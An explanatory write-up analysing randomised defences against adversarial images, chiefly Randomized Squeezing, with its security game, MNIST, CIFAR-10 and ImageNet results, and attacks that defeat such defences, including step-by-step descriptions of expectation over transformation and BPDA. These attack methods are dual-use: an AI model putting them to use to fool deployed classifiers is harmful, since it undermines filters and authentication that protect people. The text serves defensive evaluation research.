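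Adding noise can make an attack both less predictable and more successful. If noise raises the success probability p from 0.05 to 0.5, the attacker can no longer predict the outcome but succeeds ten times as often. The defender benefits when noise lowers p from 1 to 0.5, because the attack becomes less predictable and succeeds half as often. For an altered image that always failed without noise, adding noise either changes nothing or helps the attacker, since p can't fall below zero.

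This happened in experiments by Sharad and colleagues. They altered 100 MNIST digits with a Carlini and Wagner attack that keeps the L∞ distance small. The classifier first applied 2 × 2 median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Without noise, it mislabelled 30 of the 100 images when the target was the next digit up, and 45 when the target was the digit that the network ranked least likely. With noise, the average numbers of mislabelled images rose to 49.3 and 59.8. The increase must have come from images on which the attack always failed without noise, because it already succeeded every time on the others. Noise lowered the average success of some other attacks against the same smoothing.

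In the 2020 version, a figure about the "unpredictability of errors" shows the success probability of each altered digit, with a different smoothing window. Without noise, every value is 0 or 1. With noise, many values lie in between. The noise made the outcomes random, but for an image at 0.9 or 0.1, an attacker would still predict the outcome correctly nine times out of ten.

A low success rate may also have a cause other than noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the classifier with its randomness fixed to one value. If the attack fails, either it is weak or something else in the defence stops it. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls. Without such a test, a low advantage in EV-CSA could mean either that the attacker can't predict the outcomes or that they are all failures, which the attacker can predict perfectly.

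### The greedy attacker

The 2019 version of the paper by Sharad and colleagues measures unpredictability with an attacker who uses the Classify oracle to choose among finished samples. This greedy attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It collects a pool of altered images.
2. It sends each image to Classify many times and records how often the classifier mislabels it. This share is an estimate of p.
3. It ranks the images by their estimates and submits the N best to the Attack oracle.

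*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) had already considered repeated queries to a randomised classifier. It simulated two attackers who probe the system before attacking it. The naive attacker believed every answer and was misled. The other sent each probe several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. It used the remaining probes to learn about the classifier and then build its attack samples, whereas the greedy attacker filters the attack samples themselves.

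Suppose that the threshold is τ = 1, so the attacker wins only if all N submissions succeed. If the random values are independent from one submission to the next, the probabilities multiply:

Adv = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

In the three-sample game, this product was 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162. The N images with the highest success probabilities in a fixed pool give the largest product. They are also the best choice at any other threshold τ, because replacing an image with one that has a higher p can't reduce the chance of reaching τ.

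Multiplying the success probabilities assumes that the outcomes are independent, which the defence ensures by choosing a new seed for each image. If a classifier reused its noise for several submissions, they might all succeed or all fail together. For example, three images with p = 0.9 that fail under exactly the same noise patterns would all succeed with probability 0.9, but the product gives 0.729.

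The attacker must also estimate the probabilities from a limited number of queries. Testing 100 images 100 times each takes 10,000 queries, and for an image with p = 0.9 the estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Some images will enter the top N because their estimates were too high by chance, so the attacker should expect to succeed slightly less often than estimated. With unlimited queries to Classify, the attacker can make the estimation error arbitrarily small.

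The greedy attacker is supposed to measure unpredictability, yet for an image with p = 0.95 it can predict the outcome and be right 95 per cent of the time. It needs no knowledge of the randomisation strategy, since it only counts labels. If "tell which samples succeed" means knowing for certain, any noise that keeps p strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies even the 2018 wording, including noise that lets 99 per cent of attacks through. If it means predicting with good odds, the 2019 wording fails for every image whose p is far from 1/2, as long as the attacker may query freely.

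The product also does not bound what other attackers can achieve, because the greedy attacker takes its pool of images as given. In the tests with the Carlini-Wagner attack, the pool consisted of images altered to fool the network without its defence, and the attacker did nothing to make them more resistant to noise. An attacker who knows how the classifier adds noise can build images that are more likely to succeed.

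### Twenty-five handwritten digits

Sharad and colleagues computed the greedy attacker's advantage for MNIST digits with N = 25 and τ = 1, using the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack and 2 × 2 median smoothing. The advantage was 1 without noise and fell to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05 as they increased the noise.

A fall from 1 to 0.05 looks like a nearly complete defence. But the advantage is a product of 25 probabilities, and a product of many numbers slightly below 1 is small. The geometric mean, the single value of p that would give the same product for all 25 images, shows how well the typical image still did. For an advantage of 0.05 it is

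0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.89

The ordinary average of a set of probabilities is never below their geometric mean, so the expected number of successes is at least 25 times the geometric mean.

| Noise | Advantage at τ = 1 | Geometric mean of p | Expected successes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Lowest level | 0.55 | 0.98 | At least 24.4 |
| Middle level | 0.10 | 0.91 | At least 22.8 |
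| Highest level | 0.05 | 0.89 | At least 22.2 |

At the highest of these noise levels, the advantage fell by 95 per cent, while the expected number of successes fell by at most about 11 per cent. An attacker who predicted that all 25 images would succeed would have been right about 22 times. The noise made a perfect score unlikely, but the results do not show that the attacker was unable to tell which images would work.

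N also has a large effect on the advantage. If every image has p = 0.95, the advantage at τ = 1 is 0.28 for 25 images, 0.08 for 50 and 0.006 for 100. For any fixed p below 1, a researcher can make the advantage arbitrarily small by increasing N. A longer key makes forgery harder, but a larger N only increases the number of images the attacker must get mislabelled, and the classifier still mislabels 95 per cent of them.

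A larger N can even reverse the comparison. Without noise, the smoothed classifier mislabelled 30 or 45 of the 100 altered digits, depending on the target. An attacker who needed 25 successes therefore had an advantage of 1, while one who needed 50 would have had an advantage of 0. With the noise that raised the averages to 49.3 and 59.8, at least 50 of the images must have had some chance of succeeding, because each image can contribute at most one success to the total. The advantage for N = 50 would therefore be above zero, though probably tiny. On the same images, noise counts as a great improvement for N = 25 and a very slight deterioration for N = 50.

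### How the threshold decides the verdict

The threshold matters even more than the number of samples. The table gives the advantage for N = 25 if all submitted images have the same p and the draws are independent. For τ = 0.8 the attacker needs at least 20 successes, and for τ = 0.04 one is enough.

| Success probability p | τ = 1 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.97 | Almost 1 |
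| 0.5 | 0.00000003 | 0.002 | Almost 1 |
| 0.05 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.72 |

With p = 0.9, the defence appears strong at τ = 1 and nearly useless at τ = 0.8, even though the classifier and the images are the same. With p = 0.05, the defence stops 95 per cent of submissions, but an attacker who needs only one success will probably get it.

Sharad and colleagues connected τ = 1 with systems that ask for a PIN or password and strictly limit the number of attempts, and they also mentioned face recognition on phones. Such systems do penalize failure, but an attacker needs only one success to get into a phone, not 25. If the phone locks after one failed attempt, then N = 1 and τ = 1, and the advantage is the p of the attacker's best image. In the MNIST test with the most noise, the best image must have had a p of at least 0.89, since the largest of 25 numbers can't be below their geometric mean.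 If a phone with a similar weakness allowed one attempt, the attacker would usually get in.

If the phone allows three attempts, the attacker still needs only one success, so the right threshold is 1/3. The attacker gets in with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is above 0.99 for p = 0.89 and about 0.14 for p = 0.05. A threshold of 1 with N = 25 would describe a stranger who has to pass 25 separate checks without a rejection, which could happen in a building with a camera at every door but not in an ordinary login.

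The comparison with a PIN also shows why low success matters more than unpredictability. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The outcome is highly predictable, since always predicting failure is right 99.99 per cent of the time. The PIN protects the account because p is tiny and the system allows few attempts. Noise that left p at 0.89 would not give comparable protection, however random the individual outcomes were.

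For a malware filter, the right threshold depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who sends a malicious file to 10,000 people, each behind a separate copy of the filter, cares mainly about how many of the files get through. If each filter draws its own noise and p = 0.05, about 500 will get through. Identical deterministic filters would let through all 10,000 or none. The useful measure here is the average success rate, or a threshold set at the number of infections the attacker needs to make the effort worthwhile.

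An intruder who wants to get into one company may need only a single file to pass, and can send many. Then τ = 1/N, and fresh noise works against the defender if the intruder can resend a blocked file. If the first blocked file instead alerts the company's security staff, who then shut the intruder out, an attack that needs five different files to pass has to succeed five times in a row. Then τ = 1, and with p = 0.9 for each file, the intruder completes the attack with probability 0.59. Of these examples, this one best fits the original argument for unpredictability. A deterministic filter would let an intruder with a private copy test all five files beforehand and proceed without risk. With fresh noise, the same intruder can still estimate each p, but has a 41 per cent chance of being discovered.

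A defender rarely knows which of these attackers they will face, so they have no good basis for choosing a single τ in advance. Publishing the success probability of every sample is more informative. Sharad and colleagues plotted these probabilities in 2020 for one smoothing method. If the draws are independent, anyone can use them to calculate the greedy attacker's advantage for the N and τ that fit their system.

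## Randomized Squeezing: the defence built for unpredictability and its test results

Sharad and colleagues built a defence to make the success of adversarial examples unpredictable. They named it Mix'n'Squeeze in 2018 and had renamed it Randomized Squeezing by 2020. It adds random noise to an image, simplifies the noisy image with feature squeezing, and passes it to an ordinary trained network. The network needs no retraining, so an owner can add the defence to a classifier already in use.

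### Feature squeezing

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). The idea is that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers room to work. A squeezer removes some of it. Sharad and colleagues used three kinds:

- Bit-depth reduction limits the number of brightness levels. To keep i bits, it multiplies a brightness between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With 5 bits, a brightness of 0.4 becomes 12/31, or about 0.387. With 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, depending on whether it is below or above 0.5.
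- Median smoothing is the window filter from the MNIST tests described earlier.
- Non-local means searches a larger area for patches that resemble a given patch and replaces the patch with their average.

To detect attacks, Xu, Evans and Qi ran the network on both the original and the squeezed image and rejected the input if the two outputs differed too much. Sharad and colleagues left out the comparison and returned the network's label for the squeezed image.

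*Feature Squeezing* had already recommended adding randomness to defend against attackers who know about the squeezer, and suggested choosing the squeezer's settings at random. Randomized Squeezing instead keeps the settings fixed and adds randomness to the image.

### How the algorithm works

The owner first chooses the magnitude of the noise, δ, between 0 and 1. The classifier then does the following for each image it receives:

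1. It draws a new random key.
2. It feeds the key and a different counter value for each pixel to a pseudorandom generator, which returns a noise value spread evenly between −δ and +δ.
3. It adds the noise value to the pixel. In a colour image, the red, green and blue channels each get their own noise.
4. It clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
5. It squeezes the noisy image.
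6. It runs the network once and returns the label.

Clipping matters for accuracy. If step 4 wrapped values around instead, 1.1 would become 0.1 and a white pixel could turn nearly black. With wrapping and δ = 1, every pixel would be completely random, and Sharad and colleagues found that the network then labelled only about 10 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes.

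The table follows four pixels through the steps with δ = 0.2 and 1-bit squeezing.

| Original brightness | Noise | After noise and clipping | Squeezed with noise | Squeezed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | +0.18 | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | +0.11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The noise changes the two grey pixels and leaves the nearly black and nearly white ones as they were. With 1-bit squeezing, a pixel of brightness v can change only if it lies within δ of the cut-off, and it then does so with probability

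(δ − |v − 0.5|) / 2δ

For the pixel at 0.60 this is 0.25, and for the one at 0.35 it is 0.125. When δ is 0.2, the noise never changes the squeezed value of a pixel below 0.3 or above 0.7. Most of an MNIST image is pure black or white, so moderate noise followed by 1-bit squeezing leaves most of the image unchanged.

Once δ exceeds 0.5, the noise can also turn black pixels white. This happens to about 8 per cent of them at δ = 0.6 and about 19 per cent at δ = 0.8. Sharad and colleagues found that accuracy then collapsed suddenly. Their greedy attacker's advantage, which had fallen at low noise levels, rose sharply because the classifier kept making the same mistakes. Beyond a certain point, more noise therefore made the errors easier to predict.

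### What the generator guarantees

Sharad and colleagues argued in 2018 that the randomised classifier is much harder to beat than the deterministic one unless the attacker can infer the noise, which would mean breaking the generator. A reduction supports only part of this argument. Suppose that an attacker A makes Q queries in the EV-CSA game, counting both oracles. Replace the generator's output with truly random noise, one query at a time. If A's chance of winning changed noticeably along the way, a program B could run the whole game, check whether A wins, and so distinguish the generator from true randomness. (B can make this check under the 2020 rules, which need no access to the true class.) Hence

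|Adv(A, generated noise) − Adv(A, truly random noise)| ≤ Q · Adv_G(B)

where Adv_G(B) is B's advantage at recognising the generator's output. If no efficient program has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰, then a million queries change A's chance of winning by less than 1 in 10¹⁸. For all practical purposes, the noise is truly random.

The bound does not limit A's chance of winning against truly random noise, which could still be 1. For example, if every pixel in an altered digit is below 0.3 or above 0.7, then with δ = 0.2 and 1-bit squeezing, every possible noise pattern produces the same squeezed image. If the network mislabels that image once, it always will. The attacker needs no information about the noise, and a perfect generator would not help the defender. How often the noise changes the label depends on the network, the squeezer and the altered image, so Sharad and colleagues could find it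 out only by experiment.

### Tests against attackers who did not know about the defence

In the main experiments, the attackers were unaware of the defence and built their images to fool the network alone. Sharad and colleagues reused the altered images from the earlier tests of feature squeezing, 100 for each of 11 attacks. Six were Carlini-Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest distortion that works. These used three distance measures (L0, L2 and L∞), each with two choices of target label. The other five included the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once in the direction that raises the network's error, and two versions of JSMA, which changes a few pixels strongly. One attack was left out on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA was left out on ImageNet because it needed too much memory.

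They classified every altered image 200 times at each noise level and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all attacks, at the noise level they considered the best compromise.

| Dataset and squeezer | Altered images, no noise | Altered images, with noise | Ordinary images, no noise | Ordinary images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit | 62.70 | 60.98 | 99.33 | 99.31 |
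| MNIST, median 2 × 2 | 48.10 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 97.54 |
| MNIST, median 3 × 3 | 55.30 | 56.83 | 98.95 | 97.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit | 20.55 | 49.19 | 94.55 | 85.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 44.82 | 48.92 | 93.11 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-10, median 2 × 2 | 77.27 | 78.36 | 89.29 | 86.80 |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 53.00 | 60.58 | 91.18 | 90.90 |
| ImageNet, 5-bit | 30.56 | 67.97 | 69.40 | 63.00 |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 52.11 | 67.88 | 68.00 | 61.00 |
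| ImageNet, median 2 × 2 | 68.11 | 66.46 | 65.40 | 57.00 |
| ImageNet, median 3 × 3 | 67.22 | 62.00 | 62.10 | 52.50 |
| ImageNet, non-local means | 57.11 | 68.71 | 65.40 | 64.50 |

Noise raised accuracy on altered images in eight of the twelve settings and lowered it in four. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images in all twelve. The two largest gains came with 5-bit squeezing of colour images, where squeezing alone had done little.

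Those gains look less impressive next to the best deterministic squeezer. On CIFAR-10, with 2 × 2 median smoothing and no noise, the classifier correctly labelled 77.27 per cent of altered images and 89.29 per cent of ordinary ones, beating noise with 5-bit squeezing on both. On ImageNet, the figures were 68.11 and 65.40 per cent, both slightly higher than for noise with 5-bit squeezing. Against these particular attacks, an owner could have done about as well with a different squeezer and no randomness.

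The loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is also uncertain. Sharad and colleagues tested only 200 of them because of the computing time, so an accuracy of 63 per cent has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The figures without noise must come from a different set of images, because a score of 69.40 per cent is impossible when each of 200 images counts for half a point. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Sharad and colleagues chose δ after seeing how each value performed on the same altered images.

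Ordinary ImageNet accuracy can be lower than accuracy under attack, as in the row for 5-bit squeezing with noise. This is because attackers start with images that the network labels correctly, while the ordinary images include many that it mislabels.

The 2020 version adds a test of noise without a squeezer. On ImageNet, noise alone reached 67.82 per cent on altered images, compared with 67.97 per cent for noise followed by 5-bit squeezing, so the squeezer contributed almost nothing. This is plausible because rounding to 5 bits moves a brightness value by at most 0.016, while noise with δ = 0.1 moves it by up to 0.1. The result contradicts the 2018 version's remark that "randomness alone cannot help".

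Noise helped most against small, finely tuned alterations. With 5-bit squeezing on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against one L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack from 12 to 71.75 per cent. Against a version of JSMA, accuracy rose only from 17 to 22.06 per cent. On MNIST, 1-bit squeezing alone had failed completely against the L0 Carlini-Wagner images, and with noise the classifier labelled only about 1 per cent of them correctly. An L0 attack changes few pixels but may change them from black to white, and noise with δ = 0.2 cannot reverse that.

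Sharad and colleagues also tested two older randomised defences. Cropping-rescaling, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it to the original size. Region-based classification, by Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong, draws many random points from a small cube around the image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Guo and colleagues' results suggested that such transformations work only if the network is trained on transformed images. Region-based classification and Randomized Squeezing achieved high accuracy with unmodified networks, which makes them easier to add to existing systems.

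Voting reduces unpredictability by making the label that was already more likely nearly certain to win. Suppose a single noisy copy of an altered image receives a particular wrong label with probability 0.3 and the correct label otherwise. The majority of 101 copies is then wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If the probability is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voting therefore helps a defender when most noisy copies get the correct label, even though the attacker can predict the result.

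### Errors spread over more images

Sharad and colleagues drew a heat map to show which images the classifier gets wrong, since average accuracy does not show this. It covers MNIST with 3 × 3 median smoothing, without noise and with δ = 0.5. Each row is an attack, and each column is one of that attack's 100 altered images. The shade of a cell gives the image's success probability p, estimated from 200 runs, so the error is usually no more than a few hundredths. Adding noise moved many of these probabilities away from 0 and 1.

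The values in a row add up to the number of images that the classifier mislabels on average. When Sharad and colleagues added noise, this sum fell from 57 to 41.5 for one L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack and rose from 33 to 43.1 for an L0 attack. The average over all ten attacks fell only from 44.7 to 43.2, so the noise spread nearly the same number of errors over more images. Unless failed attempts have a downside for the attacker, 43 expected errors are almost as bad for the classifier's owner as 45 certain ones.

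### Attacks adapted to only part of the defence

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues published an attack designed to defeat feature squeezing. It modifies a Carlini-Wagner attack to find images that the network mislabels both before and after squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and that its success rate was therefore a poor measure of robustness. In 2018, Sharad and colleagues used the attack on 100 MNIST images to test whether their noise would help against an adaptive attacker.

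| Squeezer | Accuracy under attack, no noise | Accuracy under attack, with noise | Ordinary accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 1% | 96.05% | 100% |
| Median 2 × 2 | 0% | 70.20% | 96.35% |
| Median 3 × 3 | 0% | 73.75% | 94.00% |

These are the best results in any version of the paper, but the attack was adapted only to the squeezer, not to the noise. The arithmetic of 1-bit squeezing suggests why this omission matters. An attacker who wants to turn a pixel white with the least distortion raises it just above the cut-off, say to 0.51. Noise with δ = 0.2 then turns the pixel black again 47.5 per cent of the time, and an alteration that relies on many such pixels fails. An attacker who knows about the noise can instead raise the pixel to 0.7, where the noise has no effect. This adds 0.19 to the pixel's brightness and does not require predicting any random value.

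A second test in 2018 had the same weakness. Anish Athalye and colleagues had found a way to make adversarial examples that survive changes such as rotation, by optimising each image over many random versions of those changes. Sharad and colleagues applied Mix'n'Squeeze to ImageNet examples built to survive rotation, and the examples no longer worked. But nobody had optimised these images to survive pixel noise. Sharad and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, that the attack could not handle steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient.

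### The whitebox test of 2020

For the final version, Sharad and colleagues ran attacks tuned to each defence on 100 ImageNet images. They combined Athalye and colleagues' technique, now aimed at the right kind of randomness, with a way of approximating gradients through steps such as rounding. The attacker was draw-unaware and knew everything except the noise values. The attacks succeeded against Randomized Squeezing, cropping-rescaling and region-based classification. However, they ran region-based classification on a single random sample, without the vote, so the test did not cover Cao and Gong's complete method.

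Noise did make the attack harder. Doubling it from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.2 roughly tripled the number of iterations (rounds of adjusting the image) needed to bring the probability of the target label to 0.6, from about 45 to about 140. The attacker also needed more distortion as the noise grew. But the attacker does this work only once, on its own computer, and can then submit the finished image as often as it likes. The defence, meanwhile, reduces accuracy on ordinary images for as long as it is in use, and at δ = 0.1 with 5-bit squeezing, accuracy had already fallen to 63 per cent.

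Sharad and colleagues suggested that randomised classifiers might still be safe in applications that limit the attacker's distortion or force the attacker to create adversarial examples in real time. A time limit could help with something like a live camera feed, but only if the attacker cannot prepare an alteration in advance. It would not stop someone who spends a night altering a forbidden picture before uploading it. The distortion limit is harder to enforce because a deployed classifier receives only the altered image, whereas the Attack oracle in EV-CSA receives both the original and the altered image and can compare them.

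The claims changed along with the tests. In 2018, Sharad and colleagues presented the defence as protection against whitebox attackers and proposed it as part of a second authentication factor. In the 2019 version, they claimed security only against graybox and blackbox attackers. In 2020, they wrote that such techniques in their present form "cannot deter a whitebox adversary", but maintained that the noise helps against attackers who do not know about it. This last claim fits their measurements in seven of nine colour-image settings, but in only one of three MNIST settings.

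### Later tests of similar defences

Researchers still propose defences that combine noise with a filter. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that a filter can weaken both the attacker's alteration and the added noise, and reports that noise and filtering together improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Sharad and colleagues' ImageNet tests, combining noise with squeezing improved accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains. Accuracy on altered images was 2.78 per cent with no defence, 30.56 with 5-bit squeezing, 67.82 with noise and 67.97 with both. Bit-depth reduction does not average out noise as a smoothing filter does, which may explain some of the difference.

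*MOAT* (2026), which concerns attacks that make an image-recognition model waste computing time, repeats the argument that random transformations and rounding make adaptive attacks harder. It also warns that too much randomness harms accuracy on ordinary inputs. The 2020 whitebox test supports the argument, but it also shows that attackers can still succeed.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that result. *DRIFT* (2025) tested BaRT, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, against adaptive attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy dropped close to zero on all four networks. The paper's own defence kept more than 50 per cent accuracy on two of them, but Randomized Squeezing also looked strong in its first adaptive tests, so someone trying to break the new defence still needs to confirm this figure.

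*ARB4WM* (2026) studied world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds so that a program can control something in it, such as a cart balancing a pole. Simple changes to the input recovered part of the performance lost to attackers who did not account for the changes, but none removed the vulnerability once attackers adapted. Adapting helped attackers less against Gaussian noise than against median filtering or JPEG compression, which are deterministic and easier to model. This is some evidence that randomness helps, but the noise also gave weaker protection before attackers adapted, partly because it damages details the program needs.

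*GateDrain* (2026) contains the closest test to Randomized Squeezing. It attacks a system in which a small model on a device handles easy images and forwards doubtful ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker alters images so that the device forwards them all, which raises the owner's costs. *GateDrain* tried six kinds of preprocessing in 12 settings: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and Gaussian noise at three strengths each, and one setting each of median filtering, random resizing with padding, and bit-depth reduction combined with median filtering. Some appeared to help against attackers who ignored them, but when the attacker adapted to them, the device forwarded at least 99.8 per cent of the altered images in every setting.

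The noise in that experiment was much weaker than in Randomized Squeezing. Its largest standard deviation was 2/255, or about 0.008, compared with about 0.058 for uniform noise with δ = 0.1, which is about seven times as much. *GateDrain* also tested noise and squeezing separately and measured forwarding instead of wrong labels. The 2020 test by Sharad and colleagues remains the most direct evidence on Randomized Squeezing.

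## Attackers who know the method but not the random values

A draw-unaware attacker lacks only the noise values for the next query, and does not need to predict them. An altered image that the classifier mislabels under nearly all noise values will almost always succeed, even though the noise is unpredictable. The classifier is therefore protected only if such an image is hard to find within the distortion budget. A general method for finding one appeared in 2017, the year before Sharad and colleagues proposed their defence.

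### Searching for an image that works under most noise

Against a deterministic classifier, an attacker looks for the permitted alteration with the highest loss. If the classifier is randomised, the loss depends on the random values r, and the attacker maximises its average instead:

max E_r[ L(C_r(x′), y) ] over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here C_r is the classifier run with the values r, and E_r is the average over the distribution that the defence uses. The attacker wants a high success probability p, but uses the loss to work out how to change the pixels, because the loss rises gradually as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. A single run gives only a right or wrong label, which is not enough to work out those changes.

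Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this approach expectation over transformation (EOT). Nobody can average over every noise pattern, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few draws. The version common in later evaluations works as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
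2. Draw m sets of random values, r₁ to r_m, in the same way as the defence.
3. Run the classifier once with each set and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Average the m gradients and shift each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the average loss.
5. If the image now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest permitted image.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 k times, with new random values each time.
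7. Test the finished image on fresh random values to estimate p.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

x′ ← x′ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(C_{rⱼ}(x′), y) )

and the whole attack costs k × m gradient computations. Step 7 guards against an image that happens to suit the draws in the search but fails on others.

Athalye and colleagues tested a targeted version on 1,000 ImageNet images, using random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each finished adversarial image. On average, the network assigned the attacker's chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent correct for the original images under the same kinds of transformation. The average p was therefore about 0.96, although the attacker could not predict any of the random values.

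They also printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made the network label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They optimised the pattern against a rough model of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, because nobody knew the exact distribution. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know a defence's exact noise distribution either.

### Steps without a useful gradient

Randomized Squeezing adds the noise and then rounds each pixel. With 1-bit squeezing, raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the network's input. Because of the rounding, the computed gradient is zero, and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

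Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around such steps with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the classifier, and a backward pass, which traces the error back to the pixels. In the forward pass, the attacker uses the real rounding step g. In the backward pass, the attacker treats g as if it left the image unchanged:

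∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is reasonable because a squeezed image resembles the original. For a cruder step, the attacker can use another smooth function that roughly approximates it. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker must still use the real step in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

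In their 2020 whitebox test, Sharad and colleagues combined this approximation with averaging over the noise.

### How far past the boundary the attacker must go

The price of overcoming the noise is extra distortion, which is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose that a classifier labels a brightness x "light" if x + r is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, where r is uniform noise between −δ and +δ. The attacker starts from a dark input and raises it to x′. If x′ is within δ of the cut-off, the success probability is

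p = (x′ − 0.5 + δ) / 2δ

At the cut-off, p is 0.5, and it rises linearly to 1 when x′ is δ past the cut-off. The table shows the attacker's best result from a starting brightness of 0.25, with δ = 0.2.

| Budget ε | Highest permitted x′ | p without noise | p with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

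Let s be the distance from the original input to the cut-off, here 0.25. Without noise, the attacker needs a budget ε of s to succeed. With noise, the attacker needs s + δ to be certain of success. But if the attack would have succeeded without noise, p is still at least 0.5. For budgets between 0.05 and 0.25, the attacker has a chance of success only because of the noise.

The defender can't raise δ above s without the noise sometimes pushing the original input over the cut-off too. Keeping p below 1 requires δ > ε − s, so the defender can do this and still always label the original correctly only if ε < 2s. With a budget of ε = 0.3, the largest δ that always keeps the original correctly labelled is 0.25, which lowers p from 1 to 0.6.

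An image has thousands of pixels, and the region that the network mislabels may be a thin pocket surrounded by correctly labelled images. Noise can then move an altered image out of the pocket in most draws, bringing p well below 0.5. This would explain why Randomized Squeezing did so well against finely tuned alterations by attackers who ignored the noise. EOT instead searches for a wider mislabelled region, and only a test can show whether one exists within the budget. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required more distortion.

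### The randomised defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied their methods to nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The attacker knew how each defence worked but not any random values it would draw.

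Three of the defeated defences used randomness. Guneet Dhillon and colleagues randomly switched off neurons, and tested this defence only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged gradients over ten random draws and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Their strongest test attack used a small, fixed set of combinations and left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at every step, and it cut accuracy to zero.

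For these two defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also tried a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the same image ten times out of ten. An image with p = 0.9 would pass only 35 per cent of the time. Against Xie and colleagues' defence, attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet images still succeeded, so the attacker could have predicted the outcomes with confidence.

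Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed defences that included randomly cropping images and rebuilding them from patches of clean ones. They thought it crucial that attackers did not know the random values. The new attacks made the classifier assign the target label to every image, at the smallest distortion Guo and colleagues considered. By comparison, adversarial training, which needs no randomness when the classifier is in use, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distortion budget of 0.031.

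Four years later, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most of these attacks had not needed EOT. They repeated attacks on five randomised defences with one random draw per step instead of many, and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Gradient computations with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradient computations without EOT | Success without EOT |
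|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An ordinary attack takes many small steps, each with a new random draw, so it averages over the noise without being designed to. EOT helped only when the noise was strong. Against heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet, an attack using 1,000 gradient computations had a targeted success rate of 40.3 per cent with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8 per cent with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Most targeted attacks of this size still failed against the strong noise, even with EOT.

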